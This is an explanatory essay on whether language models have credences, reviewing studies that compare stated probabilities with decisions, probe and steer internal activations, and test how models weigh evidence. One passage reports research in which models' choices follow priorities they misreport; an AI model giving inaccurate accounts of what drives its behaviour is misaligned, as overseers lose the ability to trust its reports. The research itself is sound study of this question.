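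Dragonevskiy also tested relations that the penalty had not covered. Qwen became more coherent about transitive relations, such as whether one mountain is higher than another, but in the first experiment it showed no clear improvement on claims joined by "and". Once a model has been trained to make its probabilities for p and not-p add up to one, untrained relations are a better test than more questions about p and not-p.

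## Do a model's stated probabilities predict its choices?

An experimenter can ask a model how likely a patient is to have a disease, and ask it in a separate conversation to make a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reports a credence that also guides the model's actions, it should predict the decision. Knowing the decision should also not help predict whether the patient is ill once the stated probability is known.

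Suppose a model states a 50% probability of illness for each of 200 patients but recommends treatment for only 100 of them. If 50 patients in each group turn out to be ill, the choices are no better than the stated probabilities at predicting who is ill. But if 80 of the treated patients and only 20 of the others are ill, the choices are better predictors. In that case, something in the patients' records affected the choices but not the stated probabilities, so the model can't have acted on a credence of 50% for every patient.

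### Testing for information missing from the report

Yamin and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test in a paper first titled *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* and later renamed *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at its high and minimal reasoning settings on four medical tasks. The models judged whether an adult had structural heart disease, whether an adult had diabetes, whether a child had a fever, and whether a crying infant had colic. The last two tasks used probabilities that a paediatric expert had assigned to combinations of symptoms and conditions. Each task had 200 cases, and each model judged every case five times.

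The test has four steps:

1. The model states a probability for the condition and writes nothing else.
2. In a separate conversation, the model says whether it can make a diagnosis and which one it would give if it had to. It can therefore diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.
3. The researchers fit one statistical model that predicts the language model's action from its stated probability, and another that also uses the true outcome, which the language model never saw.
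4. They compare the two sets of predictions on new cases.

We can predict a choice from an outcome because the relation works in both directions. If knowing that a patient was ill helps us guess the model's choice, then knowing the choice helps us guess whether the patient was ill.

The test doesn't require specifying a utility function. An agent's credence, its utilities and some random variation determine its choice. With a credence of 0.5 that each patient is ill, a cautious agent might treat every patient, a reckless one might treat none, and an undecided one might toss a coin. None of them would treat mainly the patients who are ill, because they have the same credence for every patient.

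By a direct estimate of how much the choice and the outcome reveal about each other, all 16 combinations of model and task failed. The size of the failures varied widely. This table gives the percentage by which adding the outcome reduced the error in predicting the model's action:

| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.2% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
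| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 16.4% | 14.8% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5% | 0.9% | 22.8% | −2.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.0% | 0.6% | 8.4% | 12.3% |

GPT-5 with high reasoning did fairly well, except on colic. These sizes are rough, because the two measures sometimes disagree. For example, Llama's answers about colic depended on the direct estimate more than any others did, but adding the outcome barely improved the predictions.

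A model could fail this test even if it tried to report its credence. When GPT-5 with high reasoning judged the same patient several times, its stated probabilities typically varied by about 9 percentage points. Suppose its credence is 0.6 for one patient and 0.4 for another, but random errors lead it to write 50% for both. If it diagnoses the condition whenever its credence is above one half, it will diagnose the first patient but not the second, despite stating the same probability for both. A failure shows that the stated number isn't exactly the credence behind the choice, but not that the model is hiding anything.

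Yamin and colleagues also considered whether a language model's preferences might depend on the patient. For instance, it might diagnose older patients more readily at the same probability. They repeated the comparison after giving both statistical models the patients' details, and the outcome still improved the predictions significantly in 12 of 16 combinations. This result is harder to interpret than the first. The language model never saw the outcome, so knowing the outcome can't help predict its choice once we know everything in its prompt. The remaining gains probably arose because the statistical models hadn't fully learned how the choices depended on the patients' details.

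The stated probabilities did better on the requirement that a model's choices move in one direction as the probability rises. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant violations on any task. When models chose between diagnosing a condition and ruling it out, only Llama had violations, all on the diabetes task. The other violations involved deferral, perhaps because it lies between diagnosing the condition and ruling it out.

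In the first version of the paper, Yamin and colleagues also told the models that they would be scored by the absolute distance between their stated probability and the truth. This penalty rewards extreme answers, so an agent with a credence of 0.3 should state 0. GPT-5 with high reasoning gave numbers that differed from its usual ones by about 6 points, less than its ordinary random variation. This could mean that GPT-5 reports its credence whatever the incentive, or that it doesn't respond to penalties described in a prompt.

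### One latent belief for sixteen answers

Random errors matter less if the experimenter combines many responses. The latent belief that Smolin and Wilder inferred for each case does this. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Medicine: whether a patient in a US health survey had chronic kidney disease, and whether to screen the patient for it.
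- Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the werewolves among them: whether a particular player was a werewolf, and whether to vote that player out.
- Social science: which of two versions of a survey experiment would produce the higher average response, and which to prioritise in a new experiment.

For each case, the model answered 16 prompts. Three required it to state how likely the event was, as a number, a phrase from a five-point scale or one of five ranges. The other 13 required a decision. One of these specified no payoffs, and the other 12 set a threshold, described how bad errors would be or offered a bet.

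A single number can predict anything if we allow complicated enough rules. Its first decimal place could encode one answer, its second another, and so on. Smolin and Wilder therefore required the probability of acting to rise with the latent belief along a simple curve. If z is the latent belief and t is the value at which the model is equally likely to act or not, their rule amounts to:

odds of acting = (odds of z / odds of t)^b

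Here the odds of a number x are x / (1 − x), and b is a positive number that determines how sharply the choice changes around t. Suppose t is one third and b is 2. At a latent belief of 0.5, the odds of acting are (1 / 0.5)² = 4, so the model acts 80% of the time. At a latent belief of 0.2, it acts 20% of the time. If b is 10, these figures become more than 99.9% and less than 0.1%, which is close to a strict threshold. The rule for stated probabilities is that they equal z on average, with some random variation.

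Smolin and Wilder estimated the curves on one set of cases and tested them on another. They inferred z from the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. Their main score, the concordance index, is the proportion of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the latent belief explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their responses. The weaker models scored much lower.

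Adding a second latent number for each case made almost no difference to the predictions. This is evidence that the models used the same estimate to state probabilities and to make decisions. If they had used two unrelated estimates, a second number should have helped considerably. More flexible curves didn't help either.

The most practical result for measuring credences is that, in the best models, a single stated probability retained over 90% of the full latent belief's predictive performance above chance. If chance is 0.50 and the full latent belief scored 0.90, the stated probability alone would score at least 0.86. In the weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer substitute.

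Smolin and Wilder also checked whether decisions carried information about the outcome beyond the latent belief. For highly capable models, the average violation was below 5% of the rate at which the event occurred. This test was easier to pass than Yamin and colleagues' test, which used a single stated number, because the latent belief combined all 16 responses, including the decision being tested.

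### Three equivalent decisions

Twelve of the decision prompts came in matched sets of three. In the medical domain, one prompt instructed the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%. Another stated that failing to screen a patient with the disease would be twice as bad as screening a patient without it. The third offered a bet that would win two points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise.

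An agent that cares only about average costs or points should switch at the same credence c in all three. If a needless screening costs 1 and a missed case costs 2, screening has an expected cost of 1 − c and not screening has an expected cost of 2c. Screening is better when:

1 − c < 2c, so c > 1/3

The 2:1 bet from the opening case has the same threshold. More generally, the threshold is 1/(r + 1) when a missed case is r times as bad as a needless screening, or when a bet either wins r points or loses one. Smolin and Wilder used r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

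Smolin and Wilder then estimated the latent belief at which each model switched. GPT-5.6 Terra switched close to the instructed thresholds in all three versions, while Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off. Risk aversion could explain the weaker models' higher thresholds for bets, so Smolin and Wilder don't call those thresholds irrational.

This is one possible explanation for why a model might state 60% but refuse a bet at 2:1. If the model consistently accepts such bets only when its latent belief is above, say, 0.65, an observer who knows this can predict the refusal from the stated 60%. Both answers still depend on the same latent belief, although the model doesn't apply the payoffs as the prompt describes them.

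The thresholds also help show whether a model's stated probabilities are on the right scale, which the tests of Yamin and colleagues leave open. A model that always understated its confidence could still choose treatment more often as its stated number rose. But if it wrote 20% whenever its credence was one third, and followed the payoffs, it would start to accept 2:1 bets when its stated number reached 20%, not 33.3%. Terra's switching points are therefore evidence that its numbers are on roughly the right scale, provided it adopts the payoffs in the prompt. They are much less informative about high credences. None of the set thresholds was above 33.3%, so an agent following them should act the same way at 0.6 and at 0.9.

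In their hardest test, Smolin and Wilder predicted kinds of choices that the statistical model had not been fitted to. They replaced the separate curve for each prompt with one formula that used the threshold the prompt implied. They fitted it to two of the three versions and predicted choices in the third, then did the same with two of the three domains, and finally combined both tests. In the combined test, for instance, they could use threshold and cost decisions about kidney disease and survey experiments to predict bets about werewolves.

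For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in choices. The weaker models' choices were much harder to predict in new settings, as we would expect if their thresholds changed with how the decision was described. These results are compatible with a study's finding that some models bet against their stated beliefs, because the study used older and often smaller models.

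### The model or the conversation?

A latent belief inferred from 16 separate responses might describe the model in general without exactly matching the credence behind any one response. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses several entities to which an AI system's mental states might belong. These include the model itself, a physical instance (the hardware running the model at a given time), and a virtual instance (the model as it takes part in one conversation, on whatever hardware). Two more candidates involve a persona, the character a model adopts to suit the context, tied to either a model or an instance.

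To compare the model with the instance, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases from each domain, five times per case, without asking for a number. They then made five copies of each conversation and asked for a probability in each copy. This gave 25 probabilities per case, in five groups that each shared the same reasoning.

Typically, about half of the variance in these probabilities came from differences between the lines of reasoning. For example, suppose the average answers after different lines of reasoning have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and individual answers vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 5 points. The total variance is then 25 + 25 = 50, and half of it comes from the reasoning.

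In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder asked all 16 questions after each line of reasoning. Responses that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better than responses that followed different reasoning, sometimes by a large margin. But responses from different conversations usually still predicted one another to some extent. The model's instances seem to be broadly similar because they share the same weights, but to differ in their beliefs because of the reasoning in each conversation.

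An experimenter who wants to know the credence behind a particular decision should therefore ask the instance that will make it. Copying the conversation keeps the question from affecting the decision, since one copy can state a probability while the other decides. A similar experiment could test the effect of personas. If a model's answers differed when it acted as a medical forecaster and as a clinic's treasurer, but agreed across conversations within each role, it would be reasonable to attribute the belief to the persona.

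### What does successful prediction show?

Interpretationists think this kind of evidence can settle whether a model has beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, associate the view with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. In their version, the hypothesis that explains the system's behaviour must also treat it as rational. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretationism and some versions of dispositionalism, which identifies beliefs with dispositions, both hold that the conditions for having a belief are publicly observable.

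An interpretationist has to work out beliefs and desires together. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that on this view a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. Accepting a bet could show either confidence or a taste for risk. Smolin and Wilder state the payoffs and vary them, which narrows down the possible goals and makes the belief easier to identify. If Terra acts on a wide range of prompts as an agent with a credence of 0.4 would, an interpretationist can say that acting this way is what it is for Terra to have that credence. A weaker model might have credences only approximately, or only in some settings.

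But prediction can't be sufficient if it covers only a narrow range of behaviour. A calculator might estimate a patient's risk of kidney disease from their age, weight and medical history, and recommend screening whenever the risk exceeds a threshold the user chose. Its estimate would predict every recommendation, yet it would be strange to say that the calculator is 20% confident of anything. An interpretationist could reply that the calculator does nothing except assess kidney disease, and that its formula explains its behaviour more simply than credences would. Transfer between domains is important because no such formula also covers werewolves and survey experiments.

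A mentalist can reply that some state other than a credence might affect both the stated probabilities and the choices. In the medical cases, the model might respond to how worrying a patient's record looks. A more worrying record would raise the stated probability and make screening more likely, even if the model had no degree of confidence about the disease. This explanation is less convincing for Terra, because worry alone wouldn't make it switch its choice near 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3% when the instructions changed.

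*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) shows that a model's choices can follow a pattern that the model doesn't report accurately. Models chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software packages that differed on four attributes, such as efficacy and safety. A formula with one weight for each attribute, plus a constant, correctly predicted about 80% of new choices. But the attribute that a model named as most important was the one that contributed most in the formula only 61% of the time. That attribute may not always have been what drove the choice, and the formula's weights represent priorities, not credences. Still, the result is a reason not to infer from predictable choices alone that a model can report what drives them. Smolin and Wilder provide better evidence on this point for credences, since they found that the best models' reports did predict their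 choices.

The mentalist can also argue that the model computes its choice from a number it would state. Smolin and Wilder told the model in every prompt of their main experiment to give its reasoning first. When the threshold was 20%, a model could write that the probability was about 15%, compare the two numbers and decline to screen. Its stated probability would then predict its choice because the model had produced a similar number both times and could compare it with the threshold.

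The number could still be a credence, since a doctor who writes down 15% and compares it with 20% may be acting on her credence too. But a model could also take 15% from a survey and use it for both tasks, and the number might then be only a premise it accepts. The matched prompts can't rule this out, because they all give the model a reason to estimate the same probability.

Yamin and colleagues' prompts gave the models less opportunity for such a calculation, because the models had to reply with only their answers. Reasoning models can still work through a problem before replying, and GPT-5's choices fitted its stated probabilities better at the high reasoning setting than at the minimal one. Perhaps GPT-5 used its reasoning to estimate a probability and then chose based on it, but more reasoning could also have made both its stated probabilities and its choices more reliable.

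Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate errors in a stated probability from errors in using it. They gave models a set of past observations from which the correct probability could be worked out, and asked for probabilities and decisions separately. Suppose the correct probability is 0.5, and the loss is 2 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm. A model that states 0.2 should not act, because its stated probability gives an expected loss of 0.8 for acting and 0.4 for not acting. If it acts anyway, its decision is right given the correct probability but inconsistent with the one it stated. This suggests that the choice came from a different estimate, or from no estimate.

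When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities, it reliably chose the best action with medium reasoning, but did so only 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning. Some mismatches between a model's stated probabilities and its choices may therefore be mistakes in applying the payoffs, rather than evidence that the model acted on a different credence.

Sun and colleagues also found that training that rewarded only good decisions improved decisions without a corresponding improvement in stated probabilities, and that training that rewarded only accurate probabilities didn't necessarily improve decisions. If the same credence produced both the choice and the stated probability, we might expect an improvement in either to carry over to the other. Training on decisions could have taught the models to use payoffs better without changing their credences, but Sun and colleagues suggest that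 the models may have learned to choose actions directly from the evidence. A developer who trains a model further therefore can't assume that its stated probabilities will predict its choices as well as before.

An experimenter could test whether a written calculation explains the link by asking for decisions that depend on a probability, without mentioning probabilities or payoffs, and preventing the model from reasoning first. Kumaran's experiment on commitment comes close to this. Four of the model configurations answered without reasoning, and their confidence ratings still predicted which answers they would later withhold. The link between their ratings and their choices therefore didn't depend on writing out a number and comparing it with a threshold.

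## Does anything inside the model correspond to the number it gives?

In Kumaran's experiment on commitment, a model's confidence ratings predicted which answers it would later withhold, even when it wrote out no reasoning. A mentalist would explain this with a credence, an internal state that varies with the model's confidence and causes both the rating and the choice. The same kind of state should also cause ratings and choices across subjects, unlike the calculator that assessed only kidney disease.

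Researchers can look inside a language model for a state that corresponds to the number it gives. The model computes each next token in a series of steps called layers, and every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Anyone with access to the weights can record the activations, change some of them, and run the model again from the same starting point. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking inside the model both because this is possible and because nobody can pay a model for a good bet or an accurate forecast.

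### What would count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for an internal state that represents beliefs:

- Accuracy: the state should mostly distinguish true claims from false ones, on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. If it represents credences, they should do well under a strictly proper scoring rule.
- Coherence: the state should roughly obey the axioms of probability. It should also be the same for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and extend to claims joined by "and" or "or".
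- Uniformity: one method of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and people.
- Use: the model should rely on the state, in the way an agent relies on a belief, when it computes what to write.

Each criterion can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only for settled and fairly easy claims, which leaves room for false beliefs. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We start by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining, but we don't assume that she is right about monetary policy.

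A state can meet one criterion and fail another. Suppose some activation is high for claims that are true and easy to check online, and low for all others. It would be very accurate on a list of well-known facts. But it would be low for both p and not-p on an obscure question, so it would fail coherence.

To test whether a model uses an internal state, an experimenter has to change that state. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we alter the state that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false, and the model starts to recommend the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief. This is harder to test in general, because what a model writes also depends on its goals. True beliefs would help a model whether it aims to inform or to deceive,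 but it would write different things in each case.

### Finding a state with a probe

A probe is a small program, separate from the language model, that tries to read something from its activations. To build one for truth, a researcher runs the model on many sentences labelled true or false and records the activations at the last token of each. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The researcher adjusts the weights until the numbers fit the labels, and then tests the probe on new sentences. For example, with only two activations, 3 and 1, and weights of 1 and −1, the total is 2 and the output is:

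1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88

The probe was trained on sentences labeled true or false, so its output of 0.88 estimates how often sentences with similar activations are true, not the model's credence.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false sentences in 2023 and reported high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then noticed that the sentences contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on other negated sentences. The original probes were therefore not simply detecting whether a sentence was true.

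Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It takes a yes-or-no question, adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other, and looks for a probe whose outputs for the two copies add up to one. If the outputs are x and y, training minimises:

(x + y − 1)² + min(x, y)²

The first term is the complementarity requirement. A probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term penalises the smaller output for being above zero. The penalty is 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.01 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, and zero for outputs of 1 and 0.

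The second term makes the method poorly suited to measuring credences. If a model is 60% confident of "Yes", a probe that correctly gives 0.6 and 0.4 incurs a penalty of 0.16, while one that gives 1 and 0 incurs none. The method therefore favors something closer to full belief. The penalty alone also doesn't distinguish truth from falsity, since replacing x and y with 1 − x and 1 − y leaves it unchanged whenever the outputs add up to one.

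Levinstein and Herrmann mainly object that too many other features satisfy the same constraint. One is truth in a particular possible world. In a world where the Earth is flat, "the Earth is flat" is true and its negation is false, so a probe for truth in that world would get a perfect score. Another is being believed by most Westerners, at least on questions where most of them have a view. Their tests also showed that this method, like Azaria and Mitchell's, performed badly on negated sentences. More varied sentences would rule out some of these features, but Levinstein and Herrmann expect many to remain, so they conclude that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone.

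Evidence on the other two criteria, uniformity and use, is mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the activation pattern separating true from false claims about cities changed when the claims were negated. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity. But Marks and Tegmark also tested use directly, by altering activations that seemed to represent truth and measuring the effect on the model's judgments of true and false.

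### When does a model compute its confidence?

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model works out its confidence only when it has to state it, or earlier, while processing the answer. Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, they gave the model a trivia question together with its earlier answer and asked it to choose a phrase for its confidence without reasoning first.

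The order of the text makes it possible to test whether the model computes its confidence before it is asked for a rating or only afterwards. Activations at one token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The text contains the answer, then a line break, then the request for a rating. If the activations at the line break already encode the confidence that the model later states, the model must have computed it before reaching the request.

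Kumaran and colleagues first computed the difference between the activations for answers that the model had rated high and low, and added it to the activations in new cases, a technique called steering. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, but steering at the next token had no effect. They then copied the activations at the line break from one question to another. When a question that normally got a high rating received the activations from one with a low rating, its rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between questions with similar ratings didn't produce this shift, so the activations seem to carry the level of confidence and not just the content of the answer.

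Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the flow of information between tokens. With a short prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, the stated number changed in about 21% of cases when the model could no longer use the line break at the moment of rating. When it could no longer use the question and answer directly, the number changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control condition. So the model seems to retrieve a confidence that it computed earlier, though the effect is modest and other mechanisms may also contribute. Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval as the dominant but not the only mechanism in the settings they studied.

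The stored state also reflected more than the probability of the answer's tokens. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, whereas six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%.

These results weaken Keeling and Street's comparison with an actor, whose line "I'm 90% sure" needn't depend on anything he thinks about the claim. Gemma's rating depended on a state that it had computed from the answer before it was asked for one. But that state could still be a learned estimate of how confident a human writer would sound after giving such an answer, so the experiments don't settle whether it is a credence.

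Probes could distinguish correct from incorrect answers using the activations at another token, just after the line break, but steering there had no effect. A state can therefore track correctness fairly accurately and still fail the criterion of use, so a probe alone can't settle the question.

Kumaran and colleagues found that the line break played the same role in mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. Most of the tests also pointed to the line break in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, but there were further traces of confidence in its written reasoning. These results give some support to uniformity, which would also require that a probe trained on trivia could detect the model's confidence about mathematics.

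Some models may have useful information that isn't reflected in the number they state. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes cases in which stated confidence distinguished right from wrong answers hardly better than chance (0.5), while probes scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on the same questions. The paper calls this a readout failure, meaning that the model has the information but doesn't express it in its stated confidence. That is possible, but the probes may instead have detected something like the obscurity of the topic, which predicts errors whether or not the model is less confident about obscure topics.

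### Does the state also affect what a model does?

A credence should affect choices as well as reports. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B first had to answer every question. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probability it gave to its chosen option. They rescaled these probabilities to improve calibration, fitting the rescaling on other questions. They also asked for a confidence rating in a separate prompt. The models then got the same questions again, with abstaining as a fifth option.

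GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. A rise of 10 percentage points in its earlier confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, or the wording. But a statistical model that used only confidence left most of the variation in GPT-4o's choices unexplained.

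To test for causation, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma at the last token before its answer. They steered along the difference in average activations between 25 questions on which the probability of Gemma's answer was far above that of abstaining and 25 on which it was only slightly above or about equal. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

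This large effect is weaker evidence for a credence than it seems, because the researchers chose the two sets of questions by how strongly Gemma preferred answering to abstaining. The difference between the sets may therefore partly represent a readiness to answer, and adding that readiness would make the model abstain less.

The statistical analysis has a similar problem. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that a shift in probability from abstaining to the four answers accounted for 67% of the steering effect, and a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice accounted for 26%. But Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. A shift in probability between abstaining and answering is therefore nearly the same thing as the choice itself. A better test would be to derive the steering from the first stage,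 when the model couldn't abstain, and check whether it still changed how often the model abstained later.

The last stage of the experiment is more helpful because it varied the threshold for answering rather than the models' confidence. The prompt told the models to judge silently how likely their answer was to be correct, and to answer only if that probability was above a stated threshold. Both the threshold and the confidence measured in the first stage affected whether the models answered. GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen could write at most three tokens, which is too few to write out a probability and compare it with the threshold. DeepSeek had room to do this because its replies could be much longer.

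The models didn't all apply the threshold as instructed. A model that is 80% confident should answer when the threshold is below 80% and abstain when it is above. At that level of confidence, DeepSeek was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 76%, Gemma at 54% and GPT-4o at 46%. Gemma also rarely abstained under the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. Confidence is linked to choice in these models, but how strongly depends on the model and the prompt.

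### One signal or two?

Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the answer probabilities and found that it correlated only loosely, at about 0.3 to 0.4, with the confidence the models stated. Stated confidence was worse than calculated confidence at distinguishing right from wrong answers, but each measure helped to predict abstention even when the other was known. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that both measures partly reflect a richer internal state, with one part tied to producing an answer and another to evaluating it.

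Two noisy measures of a single credence could produce much of this pattern. If each contains its own random error, they will correlate imperfectly, and using both will predict the model's choices better than using either. The probe results allow a rough check. Activations just before Gemma's answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in calculated confidence. If a single number were responsible for both figures, and the remaining errors were independent, the correlation between the two measures should be:

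√(0.39 × 0.58) = 0.48

The published figures for Gemma imply a correlation of about 0.35. This is some evidence for more than one signal, but the gap isn't large. This evidence needn't conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that one latent belief was enough to predict the responses of their best models, which were newer and could reason before answering.

A more serious difficulty for the mentalist is that the two sets of experiments changed different states. Steering just before the answer altered whether Gemma abstained. In the study of stated confidence, interventions at that position had no effect on the rating, but steering at the last token of the answer or the line break after it did. This makes sense, since a model deciding whether to answer hasn't yet produced an answer to evaluate. Both states might depend on something earlier, such as how well the model recalls the relevant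 fact. But a credence is supposed to cause both the choice and the report, and the experiments so far have only established a different cause for each.

### Is one number enough?

Even a state that controlled both reports and choices might not behave like a belief when the evidence changes. Suppose two observers want to predict the next toss of a coin, and each starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss should be:

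(k + 1) / (n + 2)

An observer who has seen 1 head in 2 tosses and one who has seen 20 in 40 both give heads a probability of 0.5. If the next toss lands heads, the first should move to 3/5, or 0.60, and the second only to 22/43, or about 0.51. *Same Answer, Different Future* uses "content" for a belief's current prediction and "weight" for the number of new observations the belief is equivalent to.

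Credences are still adequate in principle, because a full set of them includes the weight. The two observers have the same credence that the next toss will land heads, but different credences that the toss after it will land heads if the next one does. An experimenter who elicits only one number misses this difference.

*Same Answer, Different Future* measures weight by giving a model some evidence about a coin, adding new tosses, and comparing how strongly the old and new evidence affect its estimate. If an ideal observer sees 64 tosses and then 16 more, the old proportion of heads has a coefficient of 64/82 in the final estimate, and the new proportion has a coefficient of 16/82. The weight is the number of new tosses times the ratio of these coefficients, 16 × (64/82) / (16/82) = 64, which matches the number of earlier tosses.

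The nine open models in the study, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, were far less consistent. Some prompts listed all 64 tosses, while others gave only the number of heads and tails. An ideal observer would treat these as the same evidence. The models gave the 64 tosses as much weight as 20 to 53 new observations when the tosses were listed, and 9 to 151 when they were summarized. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

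The difference remained when the models' current estimates were nearly the same. The researchers selected lists and summaries that led to estimates within 0.02 of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models tested, the new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list. In Qwen3.8-27B, they moved it 2.5 times as far after a list. Only Qwen3-32B treated the two alike, and it too gave them very different weights when asked about the expected number of heads in 100 tosses instead of the next toss.

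The number can also depend on the method used to measure it. After a list of 64 tosses, Llama 3.1 8B's next-token probability of heads followed the proportion in the list quite closely, but its explicit estimate hardly changed. When the prompt stated a rate instead, the explicit estimate followed that rate, but the next-token probability did not. If this model has a credence about the coin, at least one of these methods measures it poorly.

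Steered beliefs could be fragile too. The researchers changed the activations of two small models so that they predicted heads as if they had seen a different list. Sixteen new tosses removed most of this change, leaving at most 12% of it in Llama 3.1 8B and 24% in Qwen3 8B, while the effect of a real list fell only to 42% and 43% of its original size. An unrelated passage of the same length left the change in place, so the new evidence had undone it. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the steered change lasted at least as well as a real one. Steering a model's confidence therefore may not give it an ordinary belief, which is a further reason for caution about the abstention experiment.

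*Same Answer, Different Future* proposes that these models work out how much evidence they have from the text each time, rather than storing it. Results from models that reasoned in writing support this explanation. When three of the models first wrote down the counts and added them up, they gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were listed or summarized. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among newer proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the list and the summary a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

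A mentalist can accept that a model reconstructs its credence when it needs one. People often do the same when asked about a subject they haven't considered lately. But the same evidence should produce about the same credence each time, and in most of these models it did so only after the model had written the evidence down as a count.

### Do language models have credences?

Keeling and Street (2024) thought the best case for credences in language models would be an inference to the best explanation. For example, if a model can find its way through a simulated environment and then describe it, the best explanation might be that it has degrees of confidence about where things are. They judged this possible but unproven, because the model might rely on statistical patterns in language instead.

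They accepted that probes show models contain information about which claims are true, but saw two gaps in the argument that models therefore have credences. First, the information might not be in a belief-like state. If a model had desires, and tended to want things that happened to be true, a probe could predict truth from the strength of those desires. Second, even a belief-like state might not come in degrees, whereas a credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition.

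The later experiments narrow both gaps. The models in the abstention study compared their confidence, to some extent, with a required probability of being right, which a desire for an answer to be correct wouldn't explain. The state after the answer is also graded, since stronger steering moved the stated confidence further. Researchers changed these states and observed different reports and choices, so the evidence no longer consists only of what a probe can read.

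Keeling and Street also hold that a model's credence would have to be the same kind of state as a person's and play the same role, even though it is realised in a computer. The existing evidence covers only part of that role. The states that Kumaran and colleagues studied concern whether the model's own answer is correct. To count as credences, they would also need to be consistent between p and not-p. *Same Answer, Different Future* shows that many models don't revise their estimates consistently when they get the same evidence in a different form. The claim that some models have credences is more plausible than it was in 2024, but it is still unproven.

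The most useful next step would be to change one internal state and measure the effect on both the model's stated probability and its bets. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 80%, and an experimenter replaces the activations after the answer with those from a question on another subject, where the model said 40%. If the state is a credence, the stated probability should fall to about 40%. The model should also no longer be willing to pay 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if its answer is correct, but should still be willing to pay 0.30.
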